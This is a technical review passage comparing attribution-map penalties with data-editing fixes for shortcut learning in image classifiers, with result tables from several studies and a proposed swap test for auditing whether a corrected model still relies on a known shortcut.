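Combining a penalty with a data change can help, but outside one synthetic dataset the gains are a few points and often within the variation between runs. The gains were similarly small in Chang and colleagues' experiments with edited images, where the penalty added 1.3 points on ImageNet-9 and 3.6 on the camera traps. The combination also takes more computation. On ISIC, PGD-Ex with the penalty took 7 times as long to train as ERM, and IBP-Ex with the penalty took 3.5 times as long.

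### Eight counterexamples per group

Reweighting needs counterexamples, so a penalty might have an advantage when there are very few. Delzer and Bender tested this in their April 2026 reproducibility study by comparing RR-ClArC, the penalty on a concept direction inside the network, with Group DRO, DFR and counterfactual knowledge distillation.

Four of the tasks have two training sets of 800 images each. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class has its usual shortcut value, which leaves eight counterexamples per class. In the asymmetric version, one class has both shortcut values equally often, and only the other class has a rare group of eight images. The fifth task, classifying ovarian follicles, uses a natural dataset with larger groups.

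| Task (version) | ERM | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (symmetric) | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Squares (asymmetric) | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Smiling (symmetric) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Smiling (asymmetric) | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 65.4% | 84.4% |
| Blond hair (symmetric) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
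| Blond hair (asymmetric) | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 66.1% | 67.9% |
| Cancer in tissue (symmetric) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Cancer in tissue (asymmetric) | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

(The figures are worst-group test accuracy, with correct group labels for the methods that need them.)

RR-ClArC beat Group DRO on seven of the nine datasets and DFR on six. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 60.5% across all nine, compared with 48.4% for Group DRO and 35.8% for DFR. Counterfactual distillation had the highest average, 63.4%, but it beat RR-ClArC on four datasets, did worse on four and tied on one.

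Bender also helped develop counterfactual distillation, so the study isn't an independent test of it. Most of the average accuracies for the symmetric datasets match those Bender and colleagues published in 2025, so they appear to come from the same runs and shouldn't count as a second confirmation. The penalty's developers weren't involved in the study, which makes the penalty's good results more convincing.

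The experiment put the reweighting methods at a disadvantage, however. Delzer and Bender applied every correction to an already trained ERM network. On seven of the nine datasets, that network classified every training image correctly, including all the counterexamples. DFR then retrained the last layer on 32 of the same images, so it had almost no errors to learn from. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that using new images, as DFR's developers recommend, would probably have improved its results. DFR beat RR-ClArC on both datasets that the network hadn't memorized, symmetric Smiling and Follicles, but on only one of the other seven.

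Group DRO had to undo memorization rather than prevent it, which often took several hundred passes through the data. The search over settings was also more extensive for RR-ClArC, including the layer, how the direction was estimated and the form of the penalty.

The results are also noisy. The study trained one ERM network per dataset and reports no standard deviations, but a second set of experiments roughly indicates the variation. Delzer and Bender replaced the correct group labels with labels from SpRAy, a method that clusters attribution maps. On symmetric Squares, the clusters mislabeled only about three of 1,000 images, yet RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy rose from 53.6% to 75.2%. If so small a change in the labels can move the result by 22 points, most differences between methods on a single dataset are weak evidence that one method is better.

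The penalty also depended more on good labels than the other methods did. SpRAy labels were less accurate on the only three natural datasets where Delzer and Bender could use them.

| Task (version), SpRAy labels | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling (symmetric) | 18.8% | 40.8% | 12.6% |
| Cancer in tissue (asymmetric) | 57.5% | 38.6% | 34.7% |
| Follicles | 66.7% | 59.3% | 45.8% |

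RR-ClArC did worst of the three on all of these datasets, and on two it did worse than the uncorrected network. The wrong labels may have tilted the estimated direction toward other features.

There is moderate evidence that a concept penalty works better than reweighting when labels are accurate and each group has only eight counterexamples. A fairer test would train Group DRO from the start and give DFR a few images the network hadn't memorized.

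### No mask at deployment

*Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* (Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli, 2024) introduces ISNet, which uses an explanation penalty to avoid segmenting every new image. ISNet needs masks during training, but the deployed network is an ordinary classifier.

ISNet penalizes attribution maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the score for one class, which it calls relevance, and divides it among the network's units layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Suppose unit $j$ has activation $a_j$ and is connected to unit $k$ in the next layer by weight $w_{jk}$, and let $z_k=\sum_j w_{jk}a_j$. If $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$, then unit $j$ receives

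$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{w_{jk}\,a_j}{z_k+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k .$$

Each unit thus passes its relevance back in proportion to what the units before it contributed. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by numbers close to zero. (The first layer uses a slightly different rule.) The penalty on the background then works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every class and take the absolute value at each pixel.
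2. Divide the map by its average over the foreground.
3. Combine the background values into one number $r$, using an average that gives the largest values the most weight.
4. Add $\ln(1+r)$ to the loss, averaged over classes, color channels and images.

(The paper describes the last step as a cross-entropy applied to $r/(r+1)$, which simplifies to this expression.)

A network can reduce the gradient penalty by becoming less sensitive to everything, and dividing by the foreground average addresses this problem. In the two-feature model, the shortcut has relevance $bs$ and the core feature has relevance $ac$. Halving both weights reduces the gradient penalty $\lambda b^2$ to a quarter but leaves the ratio of the two relevances unchanged. ISNet's penalty falls only if the model relies less on the shortcut relative to the core feature. A second loss term keeps the total foreground relevance within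 a set range, so the maps neither vanish nor grow without limit.

The weighted average in the third step matters for small shortcuts. Suppose a shape covers 1% of the background and has a relevance of 10, while the rest has none. A plain average gives $r=0.1$ and a penalty of 0.10, but taking the maximum gives $r=10$ and a penalty of 2.40. Bassi and colleagues' method allows any weighting between these extremes, although training becomes less stable as the weighting gets closer to taking the maximum.

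ISNet needs a map for every class because a network can also use the background as evidence against a class. If the penalty covered only the predicted class, a background shape that indicates "pug" could still lower the scores of all the other breeds. Because each class needs its own map, training takes longer as the number of classes grows.

To test ISNet, Bassi and colleagues drew a circle, triangle or square in the background of each training image, depending on the image's label. They compared ISNet with ERM and with a pipeline that segments the image, erases the background and classifies what remains. The test images had shapes paired with the same labels as in training, no shapes, or shapes paired with the wrong labels.

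| Training | Dogs, shapes as in training | Dogs, no shapes | Dogs, misleading shapes | Faces, shapes as in training | Faces, no shapes | Faces, misleading shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 | 0.974 | 0.641 | 0.398 |
| Segment, then classify | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.518 | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| ISNet | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| ERM, trained without shapes | – | 0.556 | – | – | 0.802 | – |

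(The figures are F1 scores averaged over three dog breeds or three facial attributes.)

The shapes had essentially no effect on ISNet or the pipeline, and ISNet did about as well as a network trained on images without shapes. ISNet scored higher than the pipeline on both datasets, but the differences were within the uncertainty. Its main advantage is at deployment, where, with a DenseNet121 classifier, it ran 70% to 108% faster than the pipeline and had almost 80% fewer parameters. Removing the pipeline's segmenter after training would narrow this gap, but doing so cut its F1 score on chest X-rays from 0.645 to 0.217.

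A penalty provides this benefit only if it removes the reliance on the background. In the same experiment, the 2017 penalty raised the score on dogs with misleading shapes from 0.071 to 0.299, well below the pipeline's 0.518.

There is good evidence that an explanation penalty can replace masking at deployment, but editing the training data, as AutoBackSwap does, also avoids the need for masking then. Bassi and colleagues didn't compare ISNet with any method that replaces backgrounds. They also didn't compare it with redrawing the shapes at random, which would have been easy because they had drawn the shapes themselves.

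### When the shortcut is hard to edit

An attribution penalty doesn't require choosing a replacement for the shortcut. This matters more when a realistic edit is difficult than when the shortcut is a patch or a drawn shape. It matters little for patches and drawn shapes because the mask needed for a pixel penalty is also enough to replace the region.

In Delzer and Bender's tissue images, for example, the shortcut is a color difference between two hospitals' images, and counterfactual distillation relies on a generative model to change it. Distillation's worst-group accuracy was 45.9% on the symmetric version and 36.2% on the asymmetric one, where it did worse than the uncorrected network. RR-ClArC reached 68.7% and 54.9% without generating any images. On Chang and colleagues' camera-trap photographs, the gradient penalty also beat most of the edits.

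These cases show that a penalty can beat a poor edit, but a simpler edit might work better than either. Delzer and Bender didn't include color randomization of the tissue images, which would address the hospital difference without a generative model. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining the penalty with perturbed images, so those results don't support leaving the inputs alone. Not editing could plausibly be an advantage when no simple edit can change the shortcut, such as when a hospital's equipment affects more than color, but none of these experiments isolates such a case.

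## Attribution maps as audit evidence after a fix

A developer who has corrected a model for a known shortcut may have to convince a hospital or a regulator that the correction worked. The developer might offer attribution maps as evidence. For an ISIC classifier, the maps might highlight the colored patch before the fix and the lesion afterwards. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how the developer corrected the model.

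### When the map was a training target

An explanation penalty directly rewards a low attribution score on the marked region. The model can lower that score by dropping the shortcut, or by changing so that the map looks clean while it still uses the shortcut. An auditor can't tell from the map alone which of these happened. A data fix, such as pasting patches into malignant images, leaves the map out of the loss, so a fall in attribution on the patch is separate evidence that the model relies on it less.

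Suppose half of all corrected models still rely on the shortcut, and an attribution map highlights the shortcut region in 90% of those that do and 20% of those that don't. A clean map, one that doesn't highlight the region, then lowers the probability of reliance from 50% to 11%. Now suppose an explanation penalty makes maps clean in 70% of the models that still rely on the shortcut and 95% of those that don't. A clean map then lowers the probability only to 42%. A highlighted region would still be strong evidence of reliance, raising the probability to 86%.

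A model can satisfy a gradient penalty by being flat at the training points, as the function $3s^2-2s^3$ is at $s=0$ and $s=1$ while its output still goes from 0 to 1. Gradient maps of held-out images don't expose this if the shortcut takes the same two values there. Some other attribution methods do. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image to the real one and multiplies it by the difference between them. With $s=0$ as the baseline, an image with $s=1$ gets an attribution of

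$$\int_0^1 6s(1-s)\,ds=1 .$$

Occlusion, which blanks a region and records the change in output, also gives 1 if the blank sets $s$ to 0.

Friedrich and colleagues checked penalized networks with attribution methods that the penalty hadn't used. They measured how much of the shortcut region had attribution above a threshold. GradCAM makes a coarse map from a convolutional layer, while LIME hides random combinations of image segments and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs.

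| Training | Decoy-MNIST, input gradient | Decoy-MNIST, GradCAM | Decoy-MNIST, LIME | ISIC, input gradient | ISIC, GradCAM | ISIC, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% | 33.2% | 35.2% | 63.6% |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% | 16.6% | 27.4% | 58.9% |
| Penalty on GradCAM maps | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% | 11.9% | 0.9% | 34.7% |
| Added counterexamples | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% | 32.7% | 36.6% | 61.5% |

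Each penalty had its largest proportional effect on the type of map it trained on, which Friedrich and colleagues describe as overfitting to that explanation method. On Decoy-MNIST, the other maps improved too, and adding counterexamples lowered all three scores even though the loss included no map. Test accuracy showed that the networks trained with the 2017 penalty or with counterexamples had largely stopped using the swatch. LIME still marked about a third of it, probably a false alarm.

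On ISIC, both penalties improved the maps but not the test accuracy, and the counterexamples left the maps almost unchanged. These results don't show whether the networks still used the patches, because Friedrich and colleagues had removed images containing patches from the test set.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) compared attribution maps with model behavior more systematically. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and used a colored patch, the type of background or a color cast as the shortcut. One method penalized gradient attribution outside the clothing, and another matched the gradient map to the clothing's outline. A third added training copies that showed only the clothing on a plain background.

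Training on the maps raised the share of attribution inside the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy with random shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points. The clothing-only copies raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. Even a weak penalty changed the maps, and strengthening it had little further effect. Dembinsky and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. They also cite evidence that people can manipulate explanation maps without a matching change in the model's behavior.

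The improvement carried over best to maps closely related to the plain gradient. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and integrated gradients improved in a similar way. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the image, showed smaller and less consistent improvements.

Dembinsky and colleagues also tested whether the maps described the models correctly by replacing pixels in order of attribution and checking whether the highest-ranked ones changed the prediction soonest. In one case, where a patch matched the label 95% of the time, a combination of methods improved accuracy and the maps and made the model rely more on the clothing. Yet the maps became less accurate at predicting the effect of replacing pixels. The researchers interpret this to mean that training moved the maps toward the clothing more than it moved the model's behavior.

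### Better predictions without better maps

A data fix avoids training on the map, but the map may still be a poor check. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether networks that generalize better also have better maps. They used a ResNet-18, outlined the area where the evidence should be, and compared ERM with five corrections:

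- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the outlined area. The trained network then receives ordinary images.
- ActDiff penalizes the distance between the network's internal features for an image and for its shuffled copy.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell those two sets of features apart, and trains the classifier to prevent this.
- GradMask penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the area.
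- The 2017 penalty does the same with the summed log-probabilities.

To score a map, Viviano and colleagues took its highest-attribution pixels, as many as there were in the outlined area. They divided the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one. If the area has 1,000 pixels and 600 of the top 1,000 fall inside it, the score is 600/1,400, or 0.43.

The synthetic task was to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. In all 500 training images, the correct answer also determined which bottom corner contained a box, and in the test images the corners were reversed. ERM relied on the box and had a test AUC near 0. Masked training solved the task, although its attribution maps still highlighted the box. The two gradient penalties moved attribution away from the box, but their training was unstable and never reached the best performance. Across all training runs, better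 maps correlated with better test results.

That link disappeared in two chest X-ray tasks. In the first, the network had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two hospital datasets. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one dataset and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. The test set reversed this split. The outlined area was a circle that left out the edges of the image, where the two datasets differed visibly. In the second task, detecting pneumonia, the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray, and the outlined areas were boxes that doctors had drawn around the disease.

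| Training | Heart, test AUC | Heart, gradient overlap | Heart, occlusion overlap | Pneumonia, test AUC | Pneumonia, gradient overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Masked training | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.10 |
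| GradMask | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 2017 penalty | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.11 |

(The figures are averages over ten runs.)

Masked training had the highest AUC on the heart task, but it didn't consistently move attribution into the circle. Overlap fell slightly for the input gradient and occlusion and rose from 0.33 to 0.38 for integrated gradients. On average, the maps from masked training emphasized the shoulders even more than ERM's. On the pneumonia task, GradMask had the best gradient maps but an AUC no better than chance. ActDiff had the best AUC, but its maps were slightly worse than ERM's. Across the averages in the table, the correlation between AUC and gradient overlap is about 0.4 for the heart task and −0.2 for pneumonia. With six methods, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, which fits the weak correlation between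 saliency and accuracy that Chang and colleagues found.

The results for the 2017 penalty are weak evidence about explanation penalties in general. On both tasks, the hyperparameter search selected a penalty strength of 0.0001, the lowest allowed, so the penalty probably had almost no effect. Its low AUC on the heart task may come from other settings, such as a learning rate less than a tenth of ERM's. The paper's printed formula also squares the summed log-probabilities before taking the derivative, whereas Ross and colleagues squared the derivative. If the code follows the printed formula, the paper tested a different penalty from theirs.

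Viviano and colleagues chose settings using validation images with the reversed correlation, which a developer may not have. In a second experiment, the validation images had the same correlation as the training images, and each penalty had a fixed strength of 1. ERM's AUC on the heart task was 0.96 in validation but 0.64 in the test. Masked training, which has no strength to tune, had the highest test AUC at 0.78, followed by GradMask at 0.74.

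GradMask's pneumonia results show that a good attribution map doesn't prove the model is good. Maps can also look wrong after the data is fixed, as they did for the masked heart networks. This limits the argument that data fixes are useful because they keep the map independent of training. An independent map can still be inaccurate, and an auditor who relied on it could reject the network that generalizes best.

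A better network might have worse-looking maps for several reasons. Viviano and colleagues point out that a convolutional network can build its filters from the marked area and then respond to similar shapes elsewhere. Masked training can also leave some weight on the shortcut. If the core feature in the two-feature model has a weight of 0.8 and the shortcut a weight of 0.1, the shortcut has an eighth of the core feature's attribution, which a map would show. But accuracy with the shortcut reversed is still about 96%, compared with 97.7% without the leftover weight.

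The shortcut may also be inside the area the network is supposed to use. A difference between hospitals can affect every pixel, so a network could use it even if all its attribution were inside the circle. This may be why no correction came close to the AUC of 0.93 that ERM reached on heart data without the correlation.

The pneumonia results need extra caution because only images with pneumonia have boxes, so the shuffled area could reveal the label, as a gray hole does when only one class has holes. On pneumonia data without a shortcut, masked training had an AUC of 0.50, versus 0.76 for ERM. Viviano and colleagues warn that they used small medical datasets with large shifts, and that settling the question requires tests in other settings.

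### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An auditor may also hope that maps will reveal other shortcuts, especially since removing one can increase reliance on another. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps can do this, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They linked one class to a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background.

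To confirm that a network used the cue, the researchers took images that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the linked class. They added the cue and measured the share of predictions that switched to that class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% switched and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class. They judged the attribution maps against the results of this swap test.

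They compared maps using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table shows the results for input gradients and the hospital tag.

| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network, tag present, compared with an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
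| Normal network, tag present, compared with an ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Spurious and normal networks, no tag present | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The maps highlighted the tag when a spurious network used it, but they highlighted it almost as strongly in normal networks. On dog photographs, they highlighted it slightly more strongly in normal networks than in spurious ones. An auditor who saw a bright tag could therefore wrongly reject a sound model. For background blur, none of the attribution methods was reliable, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

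The last row represents an auditor who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning in this case. Their numbers support this less directly than their text suggests, because similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 mean the two networks' maps did differ. But in practice an auditor has no normal network for comparison, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

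The researchers also asked 200 people to rate how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model. For spurious classifiers, people who saw attribution maps gave a median rating of 3, whether or not the researchers had told them about possible shortcuts. People who saw only predictions gave a median of 4. The only group that rejected the spurious classifier, with a median of 2, knew about the possible shortcuts and saw scores for named concepts instead of maps.

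*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. The case for maps is stronger when the cue is visible and present in the image. In *Learn to Rank* (2026), researchers added a white circle to every training image of sunglasses. The circle was new to their attribution method, but after they adjusted the method to the new model for a few steps, its map moved to the circle. The researchers knew where to look, as a developer does with a known shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing the map on images that contain the suspected cue, for the class the cue indicates.

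### Swapping the region on held-out images

If the shortcut is known, an auditor can change it and observe what the model does. This test works after any fix, because it needs only the model's outputs. For the ISIC patches, it has four steps:

1. Choose held-out malignant images without a patch.
2. Paste a patch from a held-out benign image into each one, away from the lesion.
3. Make a second copy with a piece of clean skin pasted in the same place.
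4. Run all three versions through the model and compare the outputs.

The clean-skin copies show how much the editing itself disturbs the model. Nauta and colleagues made a similar check by inpainting random ovals in images that had no patches. To measure the effect of a patch, they averaged the absolute change in the predicted probability,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|P(\text{malignant}\mid x_i')-P(\text{malignant}\mid x_i)\big| ,$$

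where $x_i$ is the original image and $x_i'$ the edited copy. The absolute value prevents rises and falls from canceling, but it hides the direction of the change. Nauta and colleagues therefore also reported how many probabilities fell and how many predictions changed class.

In an invented example, model A was trained with a gradient penalty on the patches, and model B was trained on malignant images with pasted patches. Both correctly classify the same 340 held-out malignant images. Before the test, the auditor decides to accept a model only if patches change fewer than 5% of these predictions, after allowing for sampling error.

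| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of input-gradient attribution on the patch | 2% | 15% |
| Share of occlusion attribution on the patch | 35% | 12% |
| Predictions changed by a pasted patch | 128 (37.6%) | 17 (5.0%) |
| Predictions changed by pasted skin | 10 (2.9%) | 12 (3.5%) |
| Difference | 34.7 points | 1.5 points |

Model A looks better on the gradient maps, but adding patches makes it classify more than a third of the malignant lesions as benign. For model B, suppose 11 predictions change only with the patch edit, 6 only with the skin edit and 6 with both. The difference between the shares of predictions changed by the two edits then has a standard error of about 1.2 points and a 95% interval from about −0.9 to 3.8 points. Model B passes, and model A fails by a wide margin. The comparison with the skin edit matters because the patch edit changed exactly 5% of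 model B's predictions, and the pasting itself caused some of those changes.

The independence argument applies to the swap test too. Model B was trained on pasted patches, so it may have learned to handle those particular patches or the traces of that editing tool. The auditor should use different patches, positions and editing software, and add real photographs of malignant lesions with patches if any exist. The swap test still has an advantage over a map because it measures whether the output changes when the shortcut does, which is the behavior that matters.

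A similar overlap affects one of Dembinsky and colleagues' tests. They subtracted accuracy on images showing only the shortcut from accuracy on images showing only the clothing. The method that scored best had been trained on the same kind of clothing-only images. Its higher accuracy on complete images with random shortcuts is therefore better evidence that it worked than its score on this test.

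For a color cast or a texture, the auditor can change the cue across the whole image instead of swapping a region. If no realistic edit is possible, the audit has to rely more on real counterexamples.

If a model fails the swap test, attribution maps can still help show which parts of the input it relies on. The auditor should choose a different kind of method from the one used in training. For a model trained with a gradient penalty, occlusion is a better choice than SmoothGrad, although the blank region can itself affect the prediction.

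The auditor should also set the attribution method, threshold and images in advance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that evidence about circuits, the parts of a network that produce a behavior, varies across defensible analysis choices. A developer who can choose the map type and threshold after seeing the results can probably find a combination that makes the patch look unimportant. The survey *Who is Responsible?* (2025) recommends reporting an explanation's stability along with counterfactual checks. The swap test is one such check for a known shortcut.
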